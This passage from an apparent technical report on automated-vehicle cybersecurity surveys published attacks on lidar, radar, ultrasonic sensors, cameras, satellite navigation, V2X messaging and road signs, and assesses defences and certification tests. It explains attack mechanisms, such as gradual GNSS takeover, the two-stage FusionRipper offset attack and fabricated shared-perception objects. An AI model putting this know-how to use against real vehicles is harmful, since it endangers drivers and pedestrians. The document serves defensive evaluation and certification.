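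Software can also check whether the lidar points are physically plausible. For example, a real car blocks the view behind it and moves smoothly from one scan to the next. Some of these checks assume that an attacker can't fake a complete, realistic object, which is reasonable for newer lidars but wrong for the 16-channel model. Even when a check detects an attack, it may not restore a pedestrian that the attack has hidden. Flooding should be fairly easy to detect because it produces an unusually random cloud of points, but the car still has to respond without its lidar.

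Physical checks can also protect localisation. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) uses false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its position, and tests a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of motion with inertial sensor readings. The defence suppressed sudden position errors, but its settings are hard to choose when the route isn't known in advance. The attack may work less well on newer lidars, because it assumes a known scan pattern.

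### Radar

A typical car radar sends out a signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The radar measures the difference *f* between the two and calculates

*d* = *cf*/2*S*

where *S* is the rate at which the frequency rises. A false chirp that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real echo looks like an object 15 metres further away.

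The radar measures speed by comparing the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle) from one chirp to the next. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, so an object that moves 1 millimetre closer between chirps shifts the phase by half a cycle. An attacker can therefore make a stationary phantom appear to move by steadily shifting the phase of false chirps.

A simple plausibility check would compare a radar's distance and speed measurements, since an object approaching at 10 m/s should get 10 metres closer every second. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) built a single rogue radar that passes this check because it changes apparent distance and speed together, as a real moving vehicle would. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars that placed several moving phantom objects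 at chosen angles and used noise to hide real ones.

Some earlier attacks required prior knowledge of the radar. The roadside attackers in *Who is in Control?* (2020), for example, know the type of radar and the shape of its signal. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) removed this requirement with a system that listens to an unknown radar and works out its settings within a quarter of a second, according to TechRadar's *Ghost in a car shell*. The system can then add false objects, hide real ones or make real ones seem to move. A manufacturer using the attack-potential scale can therefore no longer count secrecy about the radar's settings as much of an obstacle.

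The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes another system, mmSpoof, that deceived commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away in tests with movement, so distance doesn't reliably prevent these attacks either.

The natural defence is to vary the chirps unpredictably, as newer lidars vary their pulses. If the radar changes its settings faster than the attacker can estimate them, false chirps should no longer line up with the real ones. To defeat the listening stage of *MadRadar*, the radar would have to change its settings within roughly a quarter of a second, or sooner against a faster attacker. A manufacturer that relies on this defence should have to test it against an attacker who knows that the settings change.

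### Ultrasonic sensors

Ultrasonic sensors use the same distance formula, but with the speed of sound, about 343 m/s, instead of the speed of light. A false echo that arrives a millisecond early makes an obstacle appear 17 centimetres closer. Shifting a lidar point by a similar distance requires a timing change of about a nanosecond, so ultrasonic spoofing needs roughly a million times less timing precision.

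An attacker can hide an obstacle from an ultrasonic sensor by drowning out the echo with ultrasound near the sensor's resonant frequency. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that this prevented a sensor from detecting a parked vehicle, and that adaptive spoofing could place a false obstacle at any distance within the sensor's range. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) reports that researchers have also covered the sensor or wrapped an obstacle in acoustic foam. Wrapping an obstacle in foam sends no energy into the sensor, so it belongs with attacks that alter objects.

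The harm is mostly limited to slow manoeuvres, but these include reversing towards a child. *SoundFence* (2021) also points out that a car that stops for a phantom obstacle may be hit by another vehicle.

*SoundFence* proposes a physical-layer defence that examines the received sound as well as the distance calculated from it. This is better than checking distances alone, because an attacker can make a false obstacle approach at a plausible speed. *SoundFence* distinguishes between attackers who have learned only the sensor's normal pulse period, from documents or measurements, and those who also observe the individual car's timing and speed. A defence that works against the first group may fail against the second.

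### Cameras

A strong light aimed at a camera saturates its pixels, and software can't recover detail that the sensor never recorded. Dazzling is easy to detect in the image. Sato and colleagues note in their paper on the road tests that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly, but a check that requires all three to fail would miss an attack on one. A driverless car also needs another way to sense its surroundings, because it has no human driver to respond to an alert.

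Lasers can also corrupt only part of a camera's image. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes this as an inherent vulnerability. A flickering light brightens only the rows being exposed during each flash, leaving bright bands across the image. If a camera reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds with a very short exposure, a one-millisecond flash affects about 50 of them. The rest of the image looks normal, so a check for overexposure may miss the attack, but a band across a pedestrian or traffic light can still cause detection errors.

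A global shutter, which exposes every row at once, prevents the bands but not ordinary dazzling. Cameras with overlapping views help if the attacker can reach only one of them. Both defences are physically plausible, but how well they work depends on the lens, the exposure and the detector, so the manufacturer should test them on the camera it uses.

Some cameras stabilise their images using small motion sensors, and sound at the sensors' resonant frequency can make them register movement that isn't happening. The camera then compensates for the false movement, which blurs or shifts the image. Cameras without such stabilisation aren't exposed to this attack. Radio energy can also disturb the electronics or cables that carry the image, adding noise or false colours. Shielding reduces this interference. A checksum can detect data that changed on the way to the computer, but not interference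 that entered before the camera digitised the image.

### Why compatibility tests don't cover crafted signals

Vehicles must already pass electromagnetic tests under UN Regulation No. 10, which limits the radio noise they emit and requires them to tolerate external radio fields. In the tolerance tests, a laboratory steps through a range of frequencies at a set field strength with standard modulation and watches for disturbances to important functions. This is a sensible way to check that a car keeps working near a broadcasting mast or a mobile phone.

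A vehicle can pass all of the regulation's tests and still accept a carefully timed false echo, because the test signal doesn't depend on what the sensor is doing. The signal may add noise, but it doesn't follow a radar's chirps, so it is very unlikely to imitate a car braking 30 metres ahead. The tests also use frequencies far below the 76–81 GHz band of car radars, and the regulation doesn't cover lasers or ultrasound.

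Even accidental interference between radars remains unsolved. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) notes that signals from other cars' radars can resemble real reflections and create false targets, and that the risk grows as more cars carry radar. It simulates motorway traffic to study how radars can reduce this interference. Those methods should help in ordinary traffic, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate with them.

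The attack closest to the subject of Regulation No. 10 is *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which aims radio energy at a lidar's electronics instead of light at its receiver. Its abstract, reprinted in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 PhantomLiDAR Cross Modality Signal Injection Attacks Against LiDAR* (2025), reports that the attack added and removed points and switched lidars off in tests on five commercial products. Passing the electromagnetic compatibility tests would show that a lidar tolerates the prescribed fields, but an attacker can search for the frequency and modulation that disturb a particular product most. Optical defences such as fingerprinting may not help, because the interference can enter the circuits after the light has reached the receiver.

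### Where sensor fusion fails

Sensor fusion is the most obvious defence against all these attacks, but the car needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one of them. If it brakes only when two sensors agree, fooling one may be enough to hide an obstacle. A manufacturer can vary the rule by situation, but each rule makes one kind of attack easier.

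False data from one sensor can also match the data from another. *Cyber-Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles* (Choi) reports Duke University research in which checking lidar against another sensor protected the car only at short distances. This is largely because a camera measures another car's direction accurately but can only estimate its distance. If an attacker places false lidar points along the same line of sight, they match the camera image even though the distance is wrong. In the Duke example, the vehicle misjudged another car's position until it was too late to avoid a sudden correction.

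Darkness can also prevent cameras from serving as a backup to radar. Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers behind *MadRadar*, gives the example of a cruise control whose radar wrongly shows the car in front speeding up. At night, the cameras might not reveal the mistake in time, according to eeNews Europe's *MadRadar makes cars hallucinate*.

Adding more lidars gives limited protection. They can interfere with each other, so manufacturers tend not to point several at the same area, and hiding an object may require an attack on only one. Sato and colleagues, in the road-test paper, also consider fusion with cameras and radars far from sufficient because Level 4 vehicles depend so heavily on lidar. Their driving test doesn't settle this, since its software detected objects from lidar data alone, with no other sensor to correct errors. The researchers acknowledge that private robotaxi systems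 may have better safeguards.

### What a test would have to fix

A test of these attacks needs to define the attacker's position. An attacker in the car ahead can stay close to the sensor, while one at the roadside has to track it as it approaches. The starting distance matters just as much. In the simulations at 40 km/h, changing it by eight metres made the difference between almost no collisions and a collision every time. The definition should also include the road's shape, because the roadside device could aim only horizontally.

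Attack power should be measured at the sensor, not only at the attacker's device, because a badly focused beam loses strength on the way. Outdoors at 10 metres, an earlier team injected fewer than 1,000 points into the 16-channel lidar, while Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,500 and attributed the difference mainly to better optics. Two laboratories with different optics could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same lidar. Tests in several power classes, set separately for light, radio and sound, would show the level at which a defence begins to fail.

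The necessary duration depends on the attack. A false wall may cause hard braking after a few scans, but an attack that hides a parked car from 18 metres away until impact must last about 1.6 seconds at 40 km/h. The test should also continue after the car has reacted, to check whether it recovers when the signal stops.

Weather and light affect both the sensors and the attack. One earlier team produced about 2,500 false points at night but 1,600 by day, whereas Sato and colleagues saw no such loss with their equipment. Fog and rain may weaken the attacker's laser, but they also weaken the real echoes and impair the camera meant as a backup. A defence tested only indoors or on a clear night needs further tests before it can support approval for a wider operational design domain.

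Vehicle speed had little effect on the flooding attack's success between 10 and 60 km/h, but it greatly affects the consequences. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 79 metres from 120 km/h. Tests of a car approved for motorways should therefore include attacks at the distances it needs to stop from motorway speeds.

The tester must also decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. A laboratory that repeated only the original flooding attack would have passed the fingerprinted lidar, which the adaptive attack later defeated in the stationary test. The specification therefore needs a version date and a procedure for adding new attacks.

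## False satellite signals and false messages from other road users

A radio attack only requires a transmitter near the car, whereas a laser has to hit a small sensor. For both false satellite signals and forged V2X messages, item 4.1 of the UN threat list requires the vehicle to verify authenticity and integrity, but this requirement suits neither input well. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals as well as their contents, and the only public authentication service now in operation protects only the contents. A car can verify the signatures on V2X messages, but a correctly signed message can still contain false information.

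### How a receiver calculates its position

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light *c*. The result is the pseudorange *ρ*, which for satellite *j* equals

*ρⱼ* = |*x* − *xⱼ*| + *cb*

where *x* is the receiver's position, *xⱼ* the satellite's position and *b* the error of the receiver's clock.

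Delaying a satellite signal by 10 nanoseconds adds 3 metres to its pseudorange. If an attacker delays every signal equally, the receiver attributes the delay to its clock and its position doesn't change. To move the position, the attacker must shift each satellite's signal by a different amount, so that all of them fit the same false location. Meaconing, which berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* calls "as simple as it is devious", does this automatically by recording real signals in one place and rebroadcasting them in another.

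A sudden jump of several kilometres in the reported position is easy to notice. In a gradual takeover, the attacker transmits signals that match the real ones, slowly raises their power until the receiver locks onto them, and then shifts the position. The receiver never loses its signal and no single measurement looks wrong. The attacker has to know the target's position and speed precisely, which is difficult from the roadside but easier from a car driving behind.

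Jamming takes less skill than spoofing, because satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Poland had a surge of satellite navigation failures in the summer of 2026, which its National Institute of Telecommunications attributed to an external source, according to China Daily's *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (2026). Highway thieves in the United States have used spoofing to steal cargo, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by RNTF as *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). These thefts make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that spoofing needs rare equipment or skill, although stealing cargo doesn't require steering a truck off the road.

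### Why sensor fusion helps and how it fails

Most highly automated cars combine satellite positions with inertial sensors and with lidar scans matched to a stored map. The usual method is a Kalman filter. It predicts the car's position *x* from its recent motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement *z*. In one dimension, the corrected position is

*x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

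where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement. The less certain the prediction, the more weight the measurement gets. The filter also discards outliers, typically any measurement for which (*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*) exceeds 3.84.

Suppose the prediction and the satellite position both have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The filter rejects any satellite position more than 14 centimetres from its prediction and otherwise moves its estimate by half the difference, so one false position can shift the estimate by at most 7 centimetres. If the prediction's standard deviation later grows to 50 centimetres, the same filter accepts differences of up to 98 centimetres and moves its estimate by 99% of the difference, so one false position can shift the estimate by about 97 centimetres.

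Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) showed in *Drift with Devil* that this happens in practice. They studied the filter in Baidu's Apollo software, which normally locates a car to within about 5 centimetres, and searched for the largest position error that ten seconds of spoofing could cause. With artificial, noise-free data, the largest error was less than 8 centimetres. On a recorded drive, it was less than 50 centimetres in 71% of the ten-second windows but more than 2 metres in 14%. In that 14%, the error grew exponentially until the filter rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers. Ordinary sensor noise and errors in lidar matching caused the periods of low confidence.

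An attacker can't see when the filter is uncertain, so Shen and colleagues designed FusionRipper, an attack that finds out by trial. The attacker follows the car and spoofs a small sideways offset. If the car drifts towards the lane marking, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. The car steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, so it moves away from the lane centre in the direction opposite to the spoofed offset. On local roads, a deviation of about 0.9 metres was enough to take the car off the road, and about 2.4 metres was enough to take it into the oncoming lane.

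The table gives the results on the Apollo recording when the attack could last two minutes. Neither stage achieves much without the other.

| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Small constant offset only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing offset only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random offsets | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Across six recorded drives, the success rates were at least 97% for leaving the road and 91.3% for entering the oncoming lane, but these rates are for the best attack settings on each drive, which an attacker wouldn't know beforehand. When the team chose the settings from other drives with the same vehicle, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker also needs to measure the target's position to within centimetres. With three times the expected error, success on the Apollo recording fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

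These rates are still high, but the team fed false positions into the software rather than spoofing a moving car. It used recorded drives and a simulator in which the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier and a stop sign. The results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the filter than of how often an attacker would succeed on a real road. It is also unclear how many vehicles share the weakness, because other companies don't publish their filters.

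### Cross-checks against the road

Apollo's cameras could detect the lane markings during the attack, but the software didn't use them to check the car's position. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds this check. If the fused position doesn't match the detected lane, the car stops within its lane. On recorded drives, the method detected every FusionRipper attack without a false alarm. In a test with a vehicle-sized chassis, the protected vehicle stopped in the centre of its lane, while the unprotected one left its lane and the team had to stop it manually.

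Some roads have no lane markings, but only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on such stretches, because the attacker can't choose when the filter becomes vulnerable. A larger gap is that the team excluded an attacker who deceives the lane detector and the satellite receiver at once. Another is that the response, stopping in a traffic lane, still lets an attacker block the road.

In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) present a method that lets the car continue instead. It compares the camera's view of the lane with a detailed map and, once it detects an attack, corrects the position by combining data from other sources. They tested it in simulation and on a public dataset. This is the better response for a driverless taxi if the corrected position is accurate enough for the taxi to reach the roadside.

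Checking satellite positions against the car's own motion works even on roads without markings. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance travelled as measured by satellite with the distance measured by onboard sensors, and track how the difference changes. On one dataset, the method detected both transitions to an attack within four samples, but two transitions are very little evidence. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that an attacker can evade such checks by making the false route agree with the car's real movements and the road network. A convincing test would therefore include an attacker who has the same map as the car.

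### What Galileo's authentication protects

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has the only operational service for authenticating navigation messages. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), lets a receiver check that the orbit and time data come from Galileo and that nobody has altered them. A satellite sends the data, followed by a short tag calculated from the data with a secret key. About half a minute later, it sends the key. The receiver then recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it received.

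The keys form a chain in which each key is a one-way hash of the next:

*Kᵢ* = Hash(*Kᵢ₊₁*)

Galileo publishes the keys in reverse order, so anyone can trace a published key back to a digitally signed root key but cannot calculate future keys. However, old keys are public, and an attacker could use them to forge data for a time in the past. A receiver therefore needs an independent source of time and must reject signals whose time differs from its own clock by more than a limit, typically 30 seconds.

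Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested this safeguard on two commercial receivers. One correctly rejected recorded signals more than 30 seconds old. When the team also falsified the receivers' clocks, one accepted signals 150 seconds old and the other accepted signals more than two days old. The team also forged signals that made a receiver report four locations of their choice, with valid authentication each time. The attack did not break the cryptography. It worked reliably only within about four metres, though stronger equipment could extend that range. An authenticated time source and a rule against clocks jumping backwards would address the weakness.

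A secure clock doesn't stop an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals within 30 seconds, because the data are authentic and recent enough, and only the arrival times are false. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes a related attack that keeps the genuine message, forges the timing and also passes OSNMA. OSNMA doesn't protect against jamming either.

Galileo's navigation message authentication service, OSNMA, has been operational since 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a smart tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records drivers' hours but doesn't steer the vehicle. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service to uses that have no impact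 on human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it, and states that Galileo doesn't plan to certify receivers. A carmaker can use OSNMA as one layer of defence but can't present it as sufficient proof that a car's position is genuine.

The planned Signal Authentication Service should close part of the gap by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that testing began on satellites in December 2025, with the aim of covering the whole constellation within 2026. In July 2026 the centre still described the service as a future one. It won't authenticate signals in real time, so a car that relied on it alone would learn that a position was false only after using it to drive.

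### How V2X messages are signed

V2X standards included security from the start. North America uses the IEEE 1609.2 standard for signed messages and certificates, and issues the certificates through the Security Credential Management System. Europe has its own credential system and uses ETSI TS 103 097, the European telecommunications standards body's profile of IEEE 1609.2.

A vehicle enrols with the credential system and proves that it is an approved device. It then receives a set of pseudonym certificates, which are valid for a short time and don't identify the vehicle. It signs each message with the private key that belongs to its current certificate. The receiver checks the signature and traces the certificate to an authority it recognises. It also confirms that the certificate is still valid and permits this kind of message, and that the message is recent. Vehicles switch certificates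 regularly to make them harder to track by their messages.

These checks work well against outsiders. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a vehicle outside the credential system can't produce messages that pass verification, and that receivers can catch replayed messages by their timestamps and expired certificates.

When an authority finds that a vehicle is misusing its certificates, it can revoke the vehicle's right to take part. The American design distributes lists that let receivers recognise the vehicle's remaining certificates. The European system mainly stops issuing new certificates to the vehicle and lets the current ones expire. This avoids sending long lists to millions of cars, but a malicious vehicle can keep misusing its certificates until they expire.

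### Valid signatures on false statements

A signature proves that an enrolled device sent a message, but not that the message is true. An owner who tampers with a car's software can broadcast a false position with a valid key. An honest owner's car can do the same if somebody spoofs its satellite receiver, because the car then signs the wrong position and sends it to every vehicle nearby. A weakness in one of the inputs in item 4.1 can therefore undermine the other.

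In a Sybil attack, someone who controls one car's signing unit poses as several cars, for example to simulate a traffic jam. The attacker may not need to steal other cars' keys, which should be stored securely under item 4.2 of the threat list, because the privacy design may already give each car several certificates that are valid at the same time. The design also deliberately makes these certificates hard to link. Receivers can look for physical clues, such as signals from several supposed cars all coming from the same direction. The credential authority can link the certificates if its rules allow it.

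A car that receives a false warning of a stationary vehicle around the next bend can't check the warning until it reaches the bend. If it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it, and if it ignores such warnings, it loses the benefit of V2X. As a cautious compromise, the car can slow gently on an unconfirmed warning and brake hard only when its own sensors confirm it.

Signatures don't prevent denial of service. An attacker can jam the radio channel or flood it with messages, and checking the signatures on those messages takes up computing time. A car should be able to operate without V2X, because many road users don't transmit. The risk is greater for functions that depend on V2X, such as platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely by exchanging speed data.

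There is little evidence on how false messages change the way cars drive. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six attacks on cars with adaptive cruise control on a ring road. In one, a car responds to a vehicle farther ahead and ignores those in between. Electric cars recovered faster than petrol cars. However, the simulated attacks are changes to a car-following equation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may not represent real attacks. They also didn't test whether a real car would accept the false data when its own radar contradicts them.

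### Fabricated objects in shared perception

Some planned systems let cars share what their sensors detect, so that one car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind another. The cars can exchange raw lidar points, partly processed data from a neural network, or finished lists of objects. A malicious participant can easily add a false object to a list. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the other two formats are also vulnerable.

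The attacker controls one participating vehicle, holds valid credentials and wants to add or remove an object at a chosen place in the victim's view. The fabricated lidar points need realistic density and shadows. They also have to arrive without a noticeable delay, so the attacker prepares them from the previous scan, about a tenth of a second earlier. In simulated traffic, every version of the attack succeeded more than 86% of the time. The team also tested the attack with three real vehicles running Apollo and caused hazards including collisions and hard braking.

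Message security can't block an attacker who changes the data before signing them. Checks that detect laser spoofing by its unnatural shadows don't work well either, because software can calculate correct shadows for an object that doesn't exist.

Zhang and colleagues' defence compares observations from several vehicles. Each car shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. If one car marks an area as occupied and another marks it as free, at least one of them is wrong. The receiving car then compares its detected objects with the combined map. The defence detected 91.5% of attacks with 3% false positives. It requires at least one car that has a view of the area and is not controlled by an attacker, and there may be no such car on an empty road at night.

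If the 3% applied to every lidar scan, a car making ten scans a second would get a false alarm about every three seconds. Such an alarm could justify briefly ignoring the shared data, but not making an emergency stop.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that shifts the positions of objects slightly enough to evade anomaly detection, in a sequence planned to provoke unsafe driving. It also proposes a defence that checks objects individually and detects these small shifts better.

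### A plausibility check with numbers

Misbehaviour detection looks for messages that are correctly signed but implausible. The simplest checks compare a sender's successive messages with each other. Suppose a car drives at a steady 25 m/s and sends its position and speed ten times a second. After a time *t*, it should have moved about *vt*. Braking or accelerating at up to 10 m/s² could change this by 5*t*² metres, and the receiver allows another metre for positioning errors. It accepts the message if

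|distance moved − *vt*| ≤ 1 + 5*t*²

For consecutive messages, *t* is 0.1 seconds and the tolerance is 1.05 metres. The table shows the result of the check for an honest message and for illustrative versions of the falsifications that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) takes from VeReMi, a public dataset.

| Message content | Reported movement | Expected movement | Result |
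|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | accepted |
| Same position repeated | 0 m | 2.5 m | rejected |
| Random position 60 m away | 60 m | 2.5 m | rejected |
| Speed given as 40 m/s | 2.5 m | 4.0 m | rejected |
| Speed given as 30 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.0 m | accepted |
| Position always shifted by 20 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | accepted |
| Correct data sent half a second late | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | accepted |

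A longer interval improves the check up to a point. Over a tenth of a second, the check only catches speeds that are wrong by more than 10.5 m/s. Over half a second, the threshold falls to 4.5 m/s, so the check rejects the false 30 m/s. Over one second, the threshold rises to 6 m/s because the sender could have braked during that time. A manufacturer should therefore justify the interval it chooses as well as the tolerance.

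No interval detects the constant shift, because the false positions are consistent with each other. The receiver has to compare them with something else, such as its own radar or a map that shows the sender driving through a building. The delayed message puts the sender 12.5 metres behind its real position, and a timestamp check detects this only if the timestamp is correct. An invented car that moves realistically, beyond the range of the receiver's sensors, passes all of these checks.

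### From a suspicious message to revocation

A car can ignore a suspicious message, but only an authority can exclude the sender. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (TS 103 759, 2026) specifies how vehicles report to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which compares reports from different vehicles and can trigger revocation. A report may contain only observations directly attributable to specific messages, which helps the authority identify the suspect despite its changing pseudonyms. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format for the American system.

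Reports to the authority can also be false. A Sybil attacker could accuse an innocent car under several identities, so the authority shouldn't treat the number of accusers alone as good evidence.

ETSI notes that the EU's certificate policy leaves the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future version, so Europe has a technical standard but no rules yet on what the system must achieve. Even a complete system would work too slowly to protect the first victim of an attack, who depends on the car's own checks.

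### What a certifier can verify today

Authentication tests are fairly mature. A laboratory can send a V2X receiver messages with missing signatures, expired certificates or the wrong permissions and check that it rejects them. China's cybersecurity standard already requires vehicles to check senders' certificates. ETSI (2023) describes interoperability tests for misbehaviour, with inconsistent speeds, positions and accelerations. ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for ITS Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2024) covers the reporting service.

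The European standard *Space - Galileo Timing Receiver* (2024) includes requirements on jamming, spoofing and OSNMA for satellite receivers that supply accurate time. Cars would need a different standard, but it could adapt this one's approach. Testers have to work in a shielded room or feed signals in by cable, because transmitting false satellite signals outdoors would endanger other users and is generally illegal.

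The table shows what a certifier could reasonably ask for and what would remain unproven.

| Input | Verifiable now | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data | Receiver rejects altered or outdated Galileo data and has a protected clock | Authenticity of unsigned data from other systems |
| Satellite arrival times | Car stays in its lane when a test shifts its satellite position gradually | Resistance to attackers who adapt to the cross-checks |
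| Jammed satellite signals | Car continues or stops safely on its other sensors | Behaviour in bad weather or with an outdated map |
| V2X signatures | Receiver rejects unauthorised, expired and replayed messages | Truth of the content |
| V2X content | Receiver rejects listed inconsistencies | Consistent lies about places out of view |
| Shared perception | Detection rate against known attacks | Performance without an honest witness |

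Most of these tests evaluate receivers and detectors, not how the car drives. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) similarly criticizes F2MD, an earlier simulation framework, for evaluating detection and reporting rather than vehicle movement. A certifier should at least ask what the car does in response to a single unconfirmed V2X message. A false message can do much less harm if the car warns or slows gently than if it brakes fully.

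### Replacing signature algorithms

A car may stay on the road for fifteen years or more, and its signature algorithm may not remain secure for that long. V2X signatures rely on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, allowing an attacker to forge the signature of any vehicle or authority. The threat list includes the use of algorithms that are, or soon will be, deprecated (item 26.3), but it has no guidance on how a manufacturer should replace them.

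The main obstacle is the size of the signatures. A V2X signature today takes 64 bytes. One made with ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes at least 2,420. If 100 cars within radio range each send ten messages a second, switching to ML-DSA would increase the data rate for signatures alone from about 0.5 to 19 megabits per second, while a common V2X channel carries about 6. Falcon, a more compact scheme, would need about 5.3, which leaves hardly any room for the messages. Vehicles may have to send messages less often or secure several with one signature, and either change could delay a warning.

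Old and new cars also have to exchange messages during the transition. New cars that accept both algorithms remain vulnerable to an attacker who can break the old one, but if they accept only the new one, they reject warnings from every older car. The authorities that run the credential systems therefore need to agree on an end date for the old algorithm, which an individual manufacturer can't set.

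A certifier can still check whether a particular car could make the change. The manufacturer should show that the secure hardware has enough memory and computing power for larger keys, that it can replace the root certificates, and that the car rejects the old algorithm after a set date. It could demonstrate this by switching a test vehicle to a new algorithm through its normal update process, which UN Regulation No. 156 already requires it to have audited. The satellite receiver must also protect its stored Galileo keys from tampering and be able to load new ones. If the signing chip supports only elliptic curves, a software update won't be enough, and the manufacturer would have to replace the chip in every car or switch V2X off.

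## Altered signs, road markings and objects

An attacker can mislead a car without sending it any signal. A sticker on a stop sign, a patch of fake dirt on the road or an oddly shaped box can cause errors in the perception model even though every sensor and ECU is working as designed. The UN threat list has no entry for such objects, although researchers have published attacks using altered road signs since 2017.

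### Fitting a pattern to a model

A neural network that recognises signs gives each possible sign a score and picks the one with the highest. In training, developers adjust the network's internal weights until the correct sign usually scores highest. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the colours of a pattern until a wrong sign scores highest. For a single digital photograph, the necessary changes can be too small to see. Such small changes stop working on the road, because the sign looks different at every distance and the camera may not register them.

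Attackers can search for one pattern that works on average across many conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this "expectation over transformation" and tested it on a 3D-printed turtle. A standard image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and recognised it correctly in two.

In the same year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar search to road signs. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the pattern *δ* that minimises

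𝔼[*J*(*f*(*x* + *Tₓ*(*M*·*δ*)), *w*)] + *λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + *P*(*δ*)

Here *x* is a picture of the sign from a collection that varies in distance, angle and lighting, and 𝔼 is the average over that collection. The mask *M* confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and *Tₓ* rotates and scales it to match the sign in picture *x*. The model *f* then classifies the result. The loss *J* is small when the model gives the wrong answer *w* that the attacker wants. The second term measures the size of the change, weighted by *λ*, and *P* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

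Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to change the object more to work under a wider range of conditions. An attack that works from 5 to 50 metres, by day and by night, is therefore likely to be easier for people to notice than one that works from a single spot.

### Why patterns often fail on other models

The search depends on *f*, the model under attack, and attackers rarely have a copy of the model in a commercial car. They can fit the pattern to a public model and hope that it also works on the car's model. But models trained on different data can rely on different details of a sign, so a pattern that fools one may not fool the other.

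An older attack known as SIB, which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none, works far less often on detectors it was not designed for. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, found that it fooled its intended detector in 98.6% of simulated cases. Its success rate on seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%.

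Transfer also affects the attack's feasibility rating, which is higher if the attacker can develop the attack on a public model than if they need confidential knowledge of the car's detector.

### The first stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make their classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This worked in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

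This experiment made the subject famous, but it tested only a classifier that the team had built and had full access to, not a complete car. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to detect the sign in the whole camera image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon raised this objection, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) still cited it. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector, and later attacks targeted detectors from the start.

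*Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign. The sticker falsifies what the camera records, so this is a sensor attack, and it requires access to the car.

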